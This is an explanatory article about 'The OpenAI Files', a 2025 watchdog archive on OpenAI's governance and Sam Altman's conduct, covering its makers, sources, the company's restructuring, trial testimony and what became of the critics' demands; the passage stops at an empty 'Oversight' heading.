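# The OpenAI Files: who made the 2025 archive, how it was built and what it was for

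## Who made the OpenAI Files, and what dispute prompted them?

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is a website that two American nonprofits, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published on 18 June 2025. It collects documents, press reports and statements by insiders about how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has governed itself and how its leaders have behaved. It runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). Media outlets had already reported much of the material over the years, as Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. The nonprofits published the collection while OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure and two state officials still had the power to stop the change.

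### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said backers including Sam Altman and Elon Musk had committed $1 billion. But OpenAI (2024) later reported only $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. The organisation's goal became artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Its leaders came to believe that building AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy.

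They responded in March 2019 by creating OpenAI LP, a hybrid company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return from it up to an agreed limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the sum invested. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only when that stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake went on to return $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

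TechCrunch's reporter understood why people called the cap on investors' returns a limit in name only, and thought a cap of 10 or 20 times their investment might have worked as well. OpenAI had already argued that if it succeeded in building AGI, it would earn orders of magnitude more than it would owe investors. By that reasoning, the cap would hardly matter if OpenAI became an ordinary successful business, but would matter a great deal if it automated most human work, as it hoped to.

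The 100x profit cap applied only to the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually, as the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". Press reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. *The OpenAI Files* accurately describes the cap as "a maximum of 100x" in its summary of findings, but its short history of the company implies that every investor had the same 100x cap.

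Besides its financial terms, the 2019 arrangement covered fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for someone else's benefit or a charity's purpose rather than one's own. OpenAI LP owed its primary duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, and investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

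### The plan of December 2024 and the retreat of May 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to replace this structure. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would swap its interest for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, a restriction that critics saw as the structure's purpose.

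The plan could proceed only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, approved it or at least did not object. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent both an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025). They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that handing control of the technology to a for-profit company put that purpose at risk. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the journalist Garrison Lovely took their case a step further, reasoning that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a company that might build AGI, so the dispute was not about fair market value. More than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups also objected, and Musk, by then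 the owner of a rival AI company, had gone to court.

OpenAI gave way on control on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would still control the business after it became a PBC and would also be a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. In a letter published with the announcement, Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" would replace the capped-profit structure. He said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense now that there were many companies in the field.

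Lovely, writing in Obsolete, did not think this made sense. If OpenAI no longer stood to make trillions, the caps would never limit investors' returns, so investors would have little reason to want them removed. The structure's complexity alone may have put investors off, though Lovely found that hard to believe.

### Why the critics were not satisfied

The argument that continued into June was about what "control" meant. It could mean the power to choose a company's directors, or it could mean that those directors must put the controller's purpose first. OpenAI's lawyers conceded the first kind of control, confirming in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Lovely obtained the letter, dated 15 May, and described it in Obsolete. Under the operating agreement then in force, the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit,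 but a PBC's directors would have to weigh the two.

If the directors had to decide whether to hold back a lucrative model on safety grounds, the old agreement required them to follow the mission. The new one would lawfully let them give weight to the lost revenue, and the nonprofit's remedy would be to replace them, perhaps after the model was out. The courts offered little reassurance, since Lovely reported that legal scholars could not find a single case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. Investors seemed untroubled by the revised plan. The finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, said that "nothing has really changed". SoftBank had put in $30 billion, with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

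This objection was serious but conditional, because OpenAI had published so few details that the group could only assess what Delaware law would provide by default. In its follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) allowed that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction". But Lovely reported that, under those defaults, five of the six safeguards the group had listed in April were still at risk and the sixth, the profit cap, was being removed. OpenAI could have met much of the complaint by writing the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as the group suggested. Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) reported the group's demand for more clarity in mid-May. On 11 June, two of the signatories, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), were still pressing the case, this time to a wider audience, in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable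 to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*.

OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to put money in because of the company's unusual structure. They also blamed much of the criticism on competitors, especially Musk.

The archive appeared a week after Dorff and Whitmer's article, and its makers took the critics' side. They wrote that the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense" but that the mission might still be sidelined. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's director, went further in the press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), describing OpenAI's duty to humanity as "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That is a stretch legally, because the attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose and an ordinary reader has no claim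 to bring. But the lawyers shared his underlying worry that a duty to the public was about to become one consideration among several. The restructuring went through in October 2025.

### The Midas Project

Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024. It is named after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. AI researchers use his story to describe systems that pursue a badly specified goal. Johnston had previously worked at The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

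He set it out in the post that launched The Midas Project's first major campaign. Competition, he argued, pushes even safety-minded AI companies to cut corners, and customers who worry about AI have no easy way to show it in what they buy. Regulation was the remedy he found most promising, but it was coming too slowly. Animal-welfare groups had faced a similar problem with eggs. Most people already disliked battery cages, and campaigners only had to connect that dislike with the eggs at a particular fast-food chain. Once some companies promised to go cage-free, the rest came under pressure to follow, and nearly all the large American food companies eventually made the promise. (Johnston conceded in a footnote that whether they would keep it was an open question.)

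Applied to AI, the method is to name one company, compare its conduct with its own promises or its peers' practice, ask for one specific change, and keep up the pressure until the company makes it. Johnston placed this between two kinds of activism he already knew, one that dismissed voluntary safety policies as whitewash and one that demanded a worldwide halt to AI development. He did not reject calls for a halt, and was a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause.

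The first target was Cognition, a startup then worth $2 billion that makes Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code on its own. Cognition had not published a policy on how it would test its models for dangers, though nearly all the leading AI companies had, and it had not answered The Midas Project's emails. The Midas Project demanded that it release a policy that met the industry standard. One reader of the post objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so a campaign against those companies would do more good. Johnston largely agreed, but he had chosen Cognition because it was making risky systems, lagged badly on safety, and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal campaigners had likewise begun with local restaurants and foie gras before they targeted McDonald's.

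The campaign did not work very well. Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers but does not commit the company to testing its own product. Later in 2024, in a fundraising appeal for The Midas Project, Johnston wrote that the campaign had not yet been strong enough and admitted to a "weak track record" from it. He also wrote that the group had not yet brought about important changes in how AI companies govern themselves. He attributed this to the group's size, because companies take a threat to their reputation seriously only when the campaign behind it has reached a critical mass. The Midas Project had spent its first months with less than $25,000, volunteers, and Johnston as its only full-time employee.

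Two smaller projects from the same months look more like the archive than the Cognition campaign does, because they record what companies promised and compare it with what they did. The group built an online tool to track changes in AI companies' safety policies, and it helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original safety and nonprofit mission. It later published a similar project, a tracker that checks sixteen companies against the safety pledges they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

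### The Tech Oversight Project

The other maker, the Tech Oversight Project, launched in Washington in January 2022 to help pass competition laws aimed at the technology industry. It promised "campaign-style" tactics, according to CPI's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022). Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, wanted it to be a "direct counterweight" to lobby groups funded by the big companies. Haworth's background is in Democratic politics. The conservative-run site InfluenceWatch lists jobs at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and at House Majority PAC, which raises money for Democratic candidates.

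In *About Us*, Tech Oversight Project describes its methods as "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics", used in Washington and in the state capitals. It names Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon there. OpenAI was a newer kind of target, and in the press release for the archive Haworth urged lawmakers to treat it as warily as they had learned to treat the others. Haworth took a much sharper tone than Johnston, accusing Altman outright of lying to board members and of self-dealing.

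### How the archive came together

When The Verge wrote about the report on launch day, Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and working on the report for about a month. The collecting therefore began around June 2024, shortly after the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their equity. Around the same time, Johnston told readers of his launch post that he was also doing some work on OpenAI, "given recent events". OpenAI announced its restructuring plan six months later, so the plan cannot have prompted the collecting, though it very probably prompted the report. Johnston would have started the report in mid-May 2025, within a couple of weeks of OpenAI's announcement that the nonprofit would stay in control.

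It is less clear which group did what. *The OpenAI Files* credits The Midas Project on its front page with collecting "hundreds of OpenAI documents, employee testimonies, and media reports". Both groups hold the copyright. Tech Oversight described the work as joint in a press release, and The Verge also called it a collaboration. A later Verge article about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, attributes the archive to The Midas Project and describes Johnston as that group's sole employee.

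Neither group says, on the front page or in the press release, who wrote the text, drew the charts or checked the claims before publication, or when Tech Oversight joined. Johnston probably did most of the research and Tech Oversight the publicity, since that is what each was set up to do. Johnston has since discussed the archive in two recorded interviews. *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, spends about seven minutes on it and also covers the use of animal-rights watchdog tactics on AI companies. In *The AI Lobby’s Dirty Tricks*, Wright (2026) spent nearly ten minutes with Johnston on the archive and The Midas Project together before turning to the AI industry's lobbying.

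## What does the archive contain, and where does its evidence come from?

*The OpenAI Files* describes itself as the most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It sorts the concerns into four areas, each with a short summary of findings and a separate, longer page. Further down, the front page has a brief history of the company, an old OpenAI promise beside a newer plan, newspaper clippings, remarks by former staff and, at the end, an outline of reforms.

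### The four areas of concern

In the restructuring area, the makers argue that the nonprofit would appear to keep control but could lose powers it needs to enforce the mission. They also write that OpenAI has "admitted" to making the changes to appease investors, though OpenAI had volunteered this in its December 2024 announcement.

The harshest findings concern Altman's integrity. *The OpenAI Files* accuses him of repeatedly lying to board members, for example by falsely saying that lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process and that one board member wanted another removed. It also says that senior employees tried to remove him at each of the three major companies he has run. For Loopt, his first startup, it reports that senior staff went to the board twice. For Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he ran later, it says he had to leave amid accusations of absenteeism and of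 putting his own enrichment first, which does not show that senior employees tried to remove him.

Under transparency and safety, the makers write that OpenAI cut the time and resources for its safety tests and rushed them to meet product deadlines. Their other main finding there is about the agreements departing employees had to sign. These agreements also come up under Altman's integrity because he denied knowing about their harshest terms.

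The last area is conflicts of interest. OpenAI counts directors as independent if they own no OpenAI equity. The makers object that this ignores directors' stakes in other companies that profit from working with OpenAI. They add that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the vote on restructuring. This is weak evidence, since directors can recuse themselves without an announcement. The objection to the definition is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what the directors did.

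### Then, now and best guesses

The front page pairs two quotations, headed "Then" and "Now". "Then" quotes OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of its capped-profit company, including its promise to be committed "legally and personally" to the mission. "Now" quotes the December 2024 announcement on the interests that a public benefit corporation has to balance.

Both halves of the comparison are OpenAI's own words about its legal duties, so a reader does not have to trust a journalist or a disgruntled employee. The "Now" half was nearly six months old when the site went up, and OpenAI had changed its plan in May. That change concerned the nonprofit's control of the company, and the balancing duty remained, so the comparison was still fair in June.

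The charts are less certain. They show OpenAI's corporate structure, the original capped-profit arrangement, the proposed replacement and Altman's personal investments. The Verge called the charts of the corporate structure and Altman's portfolio the nonprofits' "best guess". Some guessing was unavoidable because private companies and their chief executives do not have to publish this information.

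The investment chart includes Reddit, Stripe, Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences, Rewind AI and Rain AI. The Verge explained that these companies' business overlapped with OpenAI's, which could mean anything from a partnership or a supply contract to talks about a possible acquisition. When Reddit announced its partnership with OpenAI, Altman's net worth rose by about $50 million. Rain AI, a chip startup, had only a letter of intent from OpenAI to buy $51 million of chips. The makers also write that much of Altman's fortune, which they put at $1.6 billion, is in OpenAI's partners. Whether "much" is right depends on the size of each stake, which is hard for an outsider to find out.

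### How many sources, and of what kind?

In its press release, Tech Oversight Project put the number of sources at over 200. The text is a little more than 10,000 words long, so there is about one source for every 50 words, which suggests that the makers mostly quoted and summarised other people's work. The sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. Nolan also listed social media posts.

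The statements on the front page had all appeared first in posts on X or in the press. The press release's mention of "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees" could suggest that dozens of people had made statements to the two nonprofits.

How much of the archive rests on unpublished material is less clear. On the front page, the makers describe their collection as "documented concerns" and, at the foot, as "publicly documented concerns". Four months later, The Verge reported that the source material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. Neither the front page nor the press release mentions these conversations.

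The two descriptions may be compatible. Johnston could have used the conversations to learn where to look and then cited only what was already public, as journalists often do, and "publicly documented" would still be accurate. Or some of the claims may depend on people whom no reader can identify, and for those claims the phrase would be wrong. The Verge's words, "source material", fit the second reading slightly better, but its reporter was explaining what OpenAI might obtain by subpoena and may have meant everything in Johnston's files. Johnston has since described the subpoena in an interview that Futurism quoted, recalling that OpenAI wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them".

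Readers can assess the archive's evidence claim by claim. The front page gives a publication and date for every quotation from an insider. Anything on the inner pages without a published source deserves less trust than these quotations.

### Following three items back

Even a published source can be several steps away from the event. Jan Leike's statement is the most direct. Leike was one of the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. As he was leaving, he wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was writing under his own name about work he had led, and anyone can check the wording.

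It is still an opinion. Leike gave no figure in that sentence, and he went on to join Anthropic, a competitor. Insiders later put the actual allocation to safety work at only 1% to 2%, according to *Investigative report labels OpenAI's Sam Altman a sociopath*, a summary of an investigation in The New Yorker. That figure supports Leike's complaint, although the summary does not name the insiders.

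On the exit agreements, The OpenAI Files quotes a Vox reporter who writes that she has seen the agreement, so the evidence for its terms is a document rather than anyone's memory. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. The passage shows that OpenAI had the power to take this equity, but not whether it ever did.

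The finding about Altman's part is a little weaker. He said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, and the archive's makers reply that he signed documents authorizing the company to carry it out. His signature makes the denial hard to believe, but it does not quite prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents.

The two most quotable remarks on the front page are also the most indirectly sourced. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, told staff, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI." Neither of them published these words. Both quotations come from an article in The Atlantic by the journalist Karen Hao, so readers have to rely on her and her sources. Slashdot's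 *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* noted that the article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees.

The makers properly credit The Atlantic as the source, but the date they print beside each remark is 15 May 2025, when the article came out. Murati and Sutskever had spoken in 2023, around the time the board fired Altman and took him back within days. They were then senior executives in the middle of a fight over who should run the company. Because the front page also says that each of them left OpenAI in 2024, a reader could easily conclude that they made the remarks as former employees looking back.

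### What a compilation can and cannot add

Most of these items were already public by June 2025, but collecting them is useful because some problems are visible only when two documents are compared. An article about Altman's investments and an article about OpenAI's suppliers may each be unremarkable, and a reader needs both to notice that they mention the same company. Likewise, a conflict between a promise from 2019 and a plan from 2024 may be clear only when they are read together. The archive is strongest in these comparisons, which require no inside information.

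Compiling can easily make a disputed claim look better supported than it was in its original source, even though it adds no support. On 4 June 2024 The New York Times reported that a group of OpenAI insiders were complaining about "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The archive reproduces that sentence, uses "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy" as a front-page heading without "what they say", and repeats the heading's words in its findings on safety. A reader therefore sees the accusation three times, but all three could come from one newspaper sentence.

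The same event can also appear in more than one source. The front page has a Washington Post clipping from December 2023 about senior employees who had complained to the board that Altman was psychologically abusive. Murati and Sutskever were senior employees who had raised concerns about Altman with board members before the firing, so the clipping and their two quotations probably overlap. Hao's work also appears more than once. Nolan traced criticism of Altman by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, and the Atlantic article was adapted from that book. The total of 200 sources is a count of publications, and the number of separate events behind them must be a good deal smaller.

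The archive's selection of evidence is also a problem. After the board fired Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The front page includes their criticism of him but not the letter. They may have signed for reasons unrelated to trusting Altman, and Sutskever later gave such a reason, but readers weighing their criticism ought to know that they signed.

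### What Sutskever and Murati said under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to a jury in California in spring 2026, and lawyers questioned both Sutskever and Murati about the events of 2023. The testimony is much more useful for judging the archive than the verdict, which helps little. The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) recorded the company's defence that Musk had sued too late. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no smoking-gun document in the evidence presented by then.

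Sutskever stood by the substance of his criticism. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In a deposition (sworn questioning before the trial) in October 2025, he agreed that this had been his view and that he had wanted the board to fire Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* also records that he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he said at the trial that such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. This testimony is close to the remark about the button.

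He also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he had said in the deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had good reason to play down his criticism but did not, which makes it somewhat more credible.

But Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that a large part of the memo had come from Murati, including most or all of the screenshots. The memo alleged that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also never spoke to the other people the lawyer named from the memo's examples, because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

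Sutskever largely trusted Murati's account, so the two are less independent as witnesses than they appear on the front page. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who received the memo, told the court that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and not on any single cause. Gizmodo's *Anonymous sources detail Sam Altman's alleged untrustworthiness in new report* describes a document of roughly seventy pages that the board also compiled after the memos arrived. All of this evidence may come in part from the same screenshots.

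Some of the evidence has other sources. Directors had learned for themselves that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. His doubts were also older than the memo. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's collection of exhibits, includes a September 2017 email in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process". They were negotiating over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, and in the same email they told Musk that he might end up as a dictator.

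Sutskever said he had learned no new facts that changed his mind about Altman, but that the episode had taught him the importance of knowing things at first hand, a lesson that also applies to readers of the archive. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

Murati's most important evidence was first-hand. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she answered "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. In the same testimony,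 she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

She also described her criticism as "completely management related". On the archive's front page, her discomfort about Altman "leading us to AGI" reads like a warning about dangerous technology, but her sworn account is closer to that of an executive whose boss kept undermining her. Management and safety concerns can overlap, since a chief executive who misreports a legal opinion about a safety review is also a safety problem. She nevertheless opposed the board's decision to fire him, and said it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

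Altman denied any dishonesty. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The testimony also points to an apparent mistake in the archive. The makers' first example of Altman lying to board members is the story about lawyers approving an exception to a safety process, which closely matches the incident Murati described. Murati was an executive, not a board member. Sutskever's memo, which was not public when the archive came out, had a section on the incident headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). OpenAI's board separately found that Altman had not been forthcoming about a breach of the DSB's rules. Unless the makers had another incident in mind, they correctly reported what Altman was accused of saying but misidentified the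 person he said it to.

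## What did the makers say the archive was for, and what came of their demands?

On the day they launched the archive, its makers gave two accounts of what it was for. Johnston told The Verge that he and his colleagues were "just putting that information in front of the reader", who could decide what to make of it. Haworth, however, gave her own judgment in Tech Oversight Project's press release, accusing Altman of lying and self-dealing and saying that OpenAI was "putting lives at risk".

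### The launch and its coverage

The Verge published its article on 18 June 2025, the day of the launch, and mostly described the site's contents. Nolan followed two days later with a longer piece in Fortune, much of it about Altman. Rebecca Bellan's article for TechCrunch was the most sympathetic of the three. NASCUS, an association of credit-union supervisors, reprinted it (*The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, 2025). Bellan added her own complaints that AI companies take content without consent and drive up electricity costs, neither of which is among the archive's four areas of concern.

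She was careful with the chart of Altman's investments, writing only that the startups "might be" in his portfolio. But she listed the "culture of recklessness" among the issues the archive highlights without mentioning the insiders who had made the accusation or the newspaper that reported it. The makers' heading had also left them out.

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not reply to Fortune, which is weak evidence about whether the archive's claims were true. A month earlier, its lawyers had answered other critics in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Those critics were harder to ignore than a website because they had gone to an official who could block the restructuring.

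### What the makers asked for, and of whom

The front page of *The OpenAI Files* ends with "A Vision for Change", which asks OpenAI for reform in three areas. Under "responsible governance", the makers want structures that ensure careful decisions and hold the company to its commitments. Under "ethical leadership", they want unusually high standards for the people in charge, with vetting for integrity and conflicts of interest. Under "shared benefits", they want binding commitments to distribute the benefits of AI widely.

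The demands are hard to disagree with, partly because each area gets only one sentence on the front page. The makers don't say there who would do the vetting or how anyone could tell whether OpenAI had met the standard. By contrast, Johnston had made a single, specific demand of Cognition.

The press release is more concrete and lists three demands: keep the profit caps, keep the mission first, and add "robust oversight mechanisms". Haworth also wanted "lawmakers and regulators" to be warier of OpenAI. Neither the press release nor the front page names the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the officials best placed to act on the demands.

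Johnston's description of the archive was not quite right. Readers can still draw their own conclusions, but the front page gives them the makers' conclusions first. It calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of OpenAI and says the company has "a narrow window to reclaim its mission".

An advocate can still keep good records. A judge can rely on the exhibits in a lawyer's one-sided brief because the judge can check them and the other side can reply. Readers can check the archive fairly well, but OpenAI offered no reply, and the makers left out evidence in Altman's favour, such as the employees' letter demanding his return.

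The Midas Project describes its work on its website as "a combination of research, outreach, and public advocacy", which is more accurate than what Johnston told The Verge. His account is in tension with the group's practice of documenting where companies fall short and then publicly pressing them to change.

### Does OpenAI owe a duty to every reader?

Johnston's claim in the press release that OpenAI has a legal obligation to every reader is partly right, because a duty does exist. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, the court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". Not For Private Gain relied on this case in its April 2025 letter to argue that the nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the public as the charity's beneficiaries. In Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI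 recapitalization* (2025), the office of Attorney General Kathy Jennings also identified the beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which includes the archive's readers.

But a reader cannot enforce the duty. The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who cheats them. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to do that, and OpenAI has about eight billion of them. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. The court in *Oberly* put the "burden of protecting the interests of beneficiaries" on Delaware's attorney general, and California law gives that state's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts.

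A charity's directors can usually sue too, and courts sometimes hear people who have a special interest in the matter. Not For Private Gain called for attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty. Its lawyers were the closest to Johnston's position, but they did not make his claim or ask for the general public to have the same right.

They were more worried about losing the attorneys general's oversight. While the nonprofit ran the business, an attorney general could challenge its directors for putting profit ahead of the mission. If an ordinary public benefit corporation ran it instead, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. Members of the public, who could not sue in either case, would lose the official who represented them.

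Johnston went on to say that the restructuring might deprive each of us of "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled". This is harder to defend, because no individual was entitled to the profits above the caps. They belonged to the nonprofit, which could spend them on anything that served its mission.

### The August letter

On 4 August 2025 critics published an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its plans. According to a press release from Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, the organisers were The Midas Project, Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian groups. More than 100 people and organisations had signed by the launch, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI staff. The Midas Project later put the total at more than 10,000.

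The signatories called themselves "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", a more careful phrase than Johnston's. They also asked for less than the archive's makers had. They wanted answers to seven questions:

- Would OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
- Would the nonprofit lose power over the company?
- Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest?
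- What would happen to the caps on investors' profits?
- Would OpenAI commercialise AGI?
- Would it keep the commitments in its Charter?
- What were the terms of the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company?

The letter accused OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table" while it made a deal on humanity's behalf. In *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, Al-Sibai welcomed the steady stream of such letters but found it "hard to say how much these missives will ultimately matter".

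The completed restructuring settled some of the questions, but OpenAI only partly answered those about the profit caps. It removed the caps without disclosing what they had been, so nobody outside the company could work out exactly what the nonprofit had given up.

### The profit caps

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Both had first obtained commitments from OpenAI. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and compared them with the company's earlier plans.

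The archive's makers did not get the caps on investor returns that they demanded. Investors now hold shares with no limit on their returns, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains no condition about caps. Granting this demand would have been especially expensive for OpenAI. It had raised $6.6 billion in 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured and let investors own uncapped shares, according to Fortune (2026).

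The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. It also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Under the old structure it reportedly held only about 2%, but it was entitled to all profits above the caps.

Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI makes. If we assume, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and any later dilution of the nonprofit's shares, the results would be roughly as follows.

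| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $780 billion |

On these assumptions, the old structure becomes better for the nonprofit once total payouts exceed the caps by about a third, no matter how high the caps were set.

The Midas Project was thinking of the larger payouts when it protested that the nonprofit had already been "entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows". The blogger Zvi, who quoted the statement in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, dismissed a calculation valuing OpenAI at $30.9 trillion as "deeply silly", but still thought that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from profits above $1 trillion. Someone who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary large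 technology company should think the nonprofit got a better deal.

The warrant pays out only if the company grows very quickly. Not For Private Gain also warned that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

### The mission

The demand that the mission come first partly succeeded. On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule covers the critics' example of a lucrative model that might be dangerous. On other matters, the directors can balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the mission and profit might easily conflict.

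A lot depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, the company had still not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase.

Accounts also differ on whether the mission has changed. Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, wrote in Fortune that a change to OpenAI's mission statement showed it was giving up safety for profit. Not For Private Gain found no public update to the mission since the restructuring. Both could be right, because California's memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI could describe its mission differently elsewhere without amending the certificate.

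### Oversight

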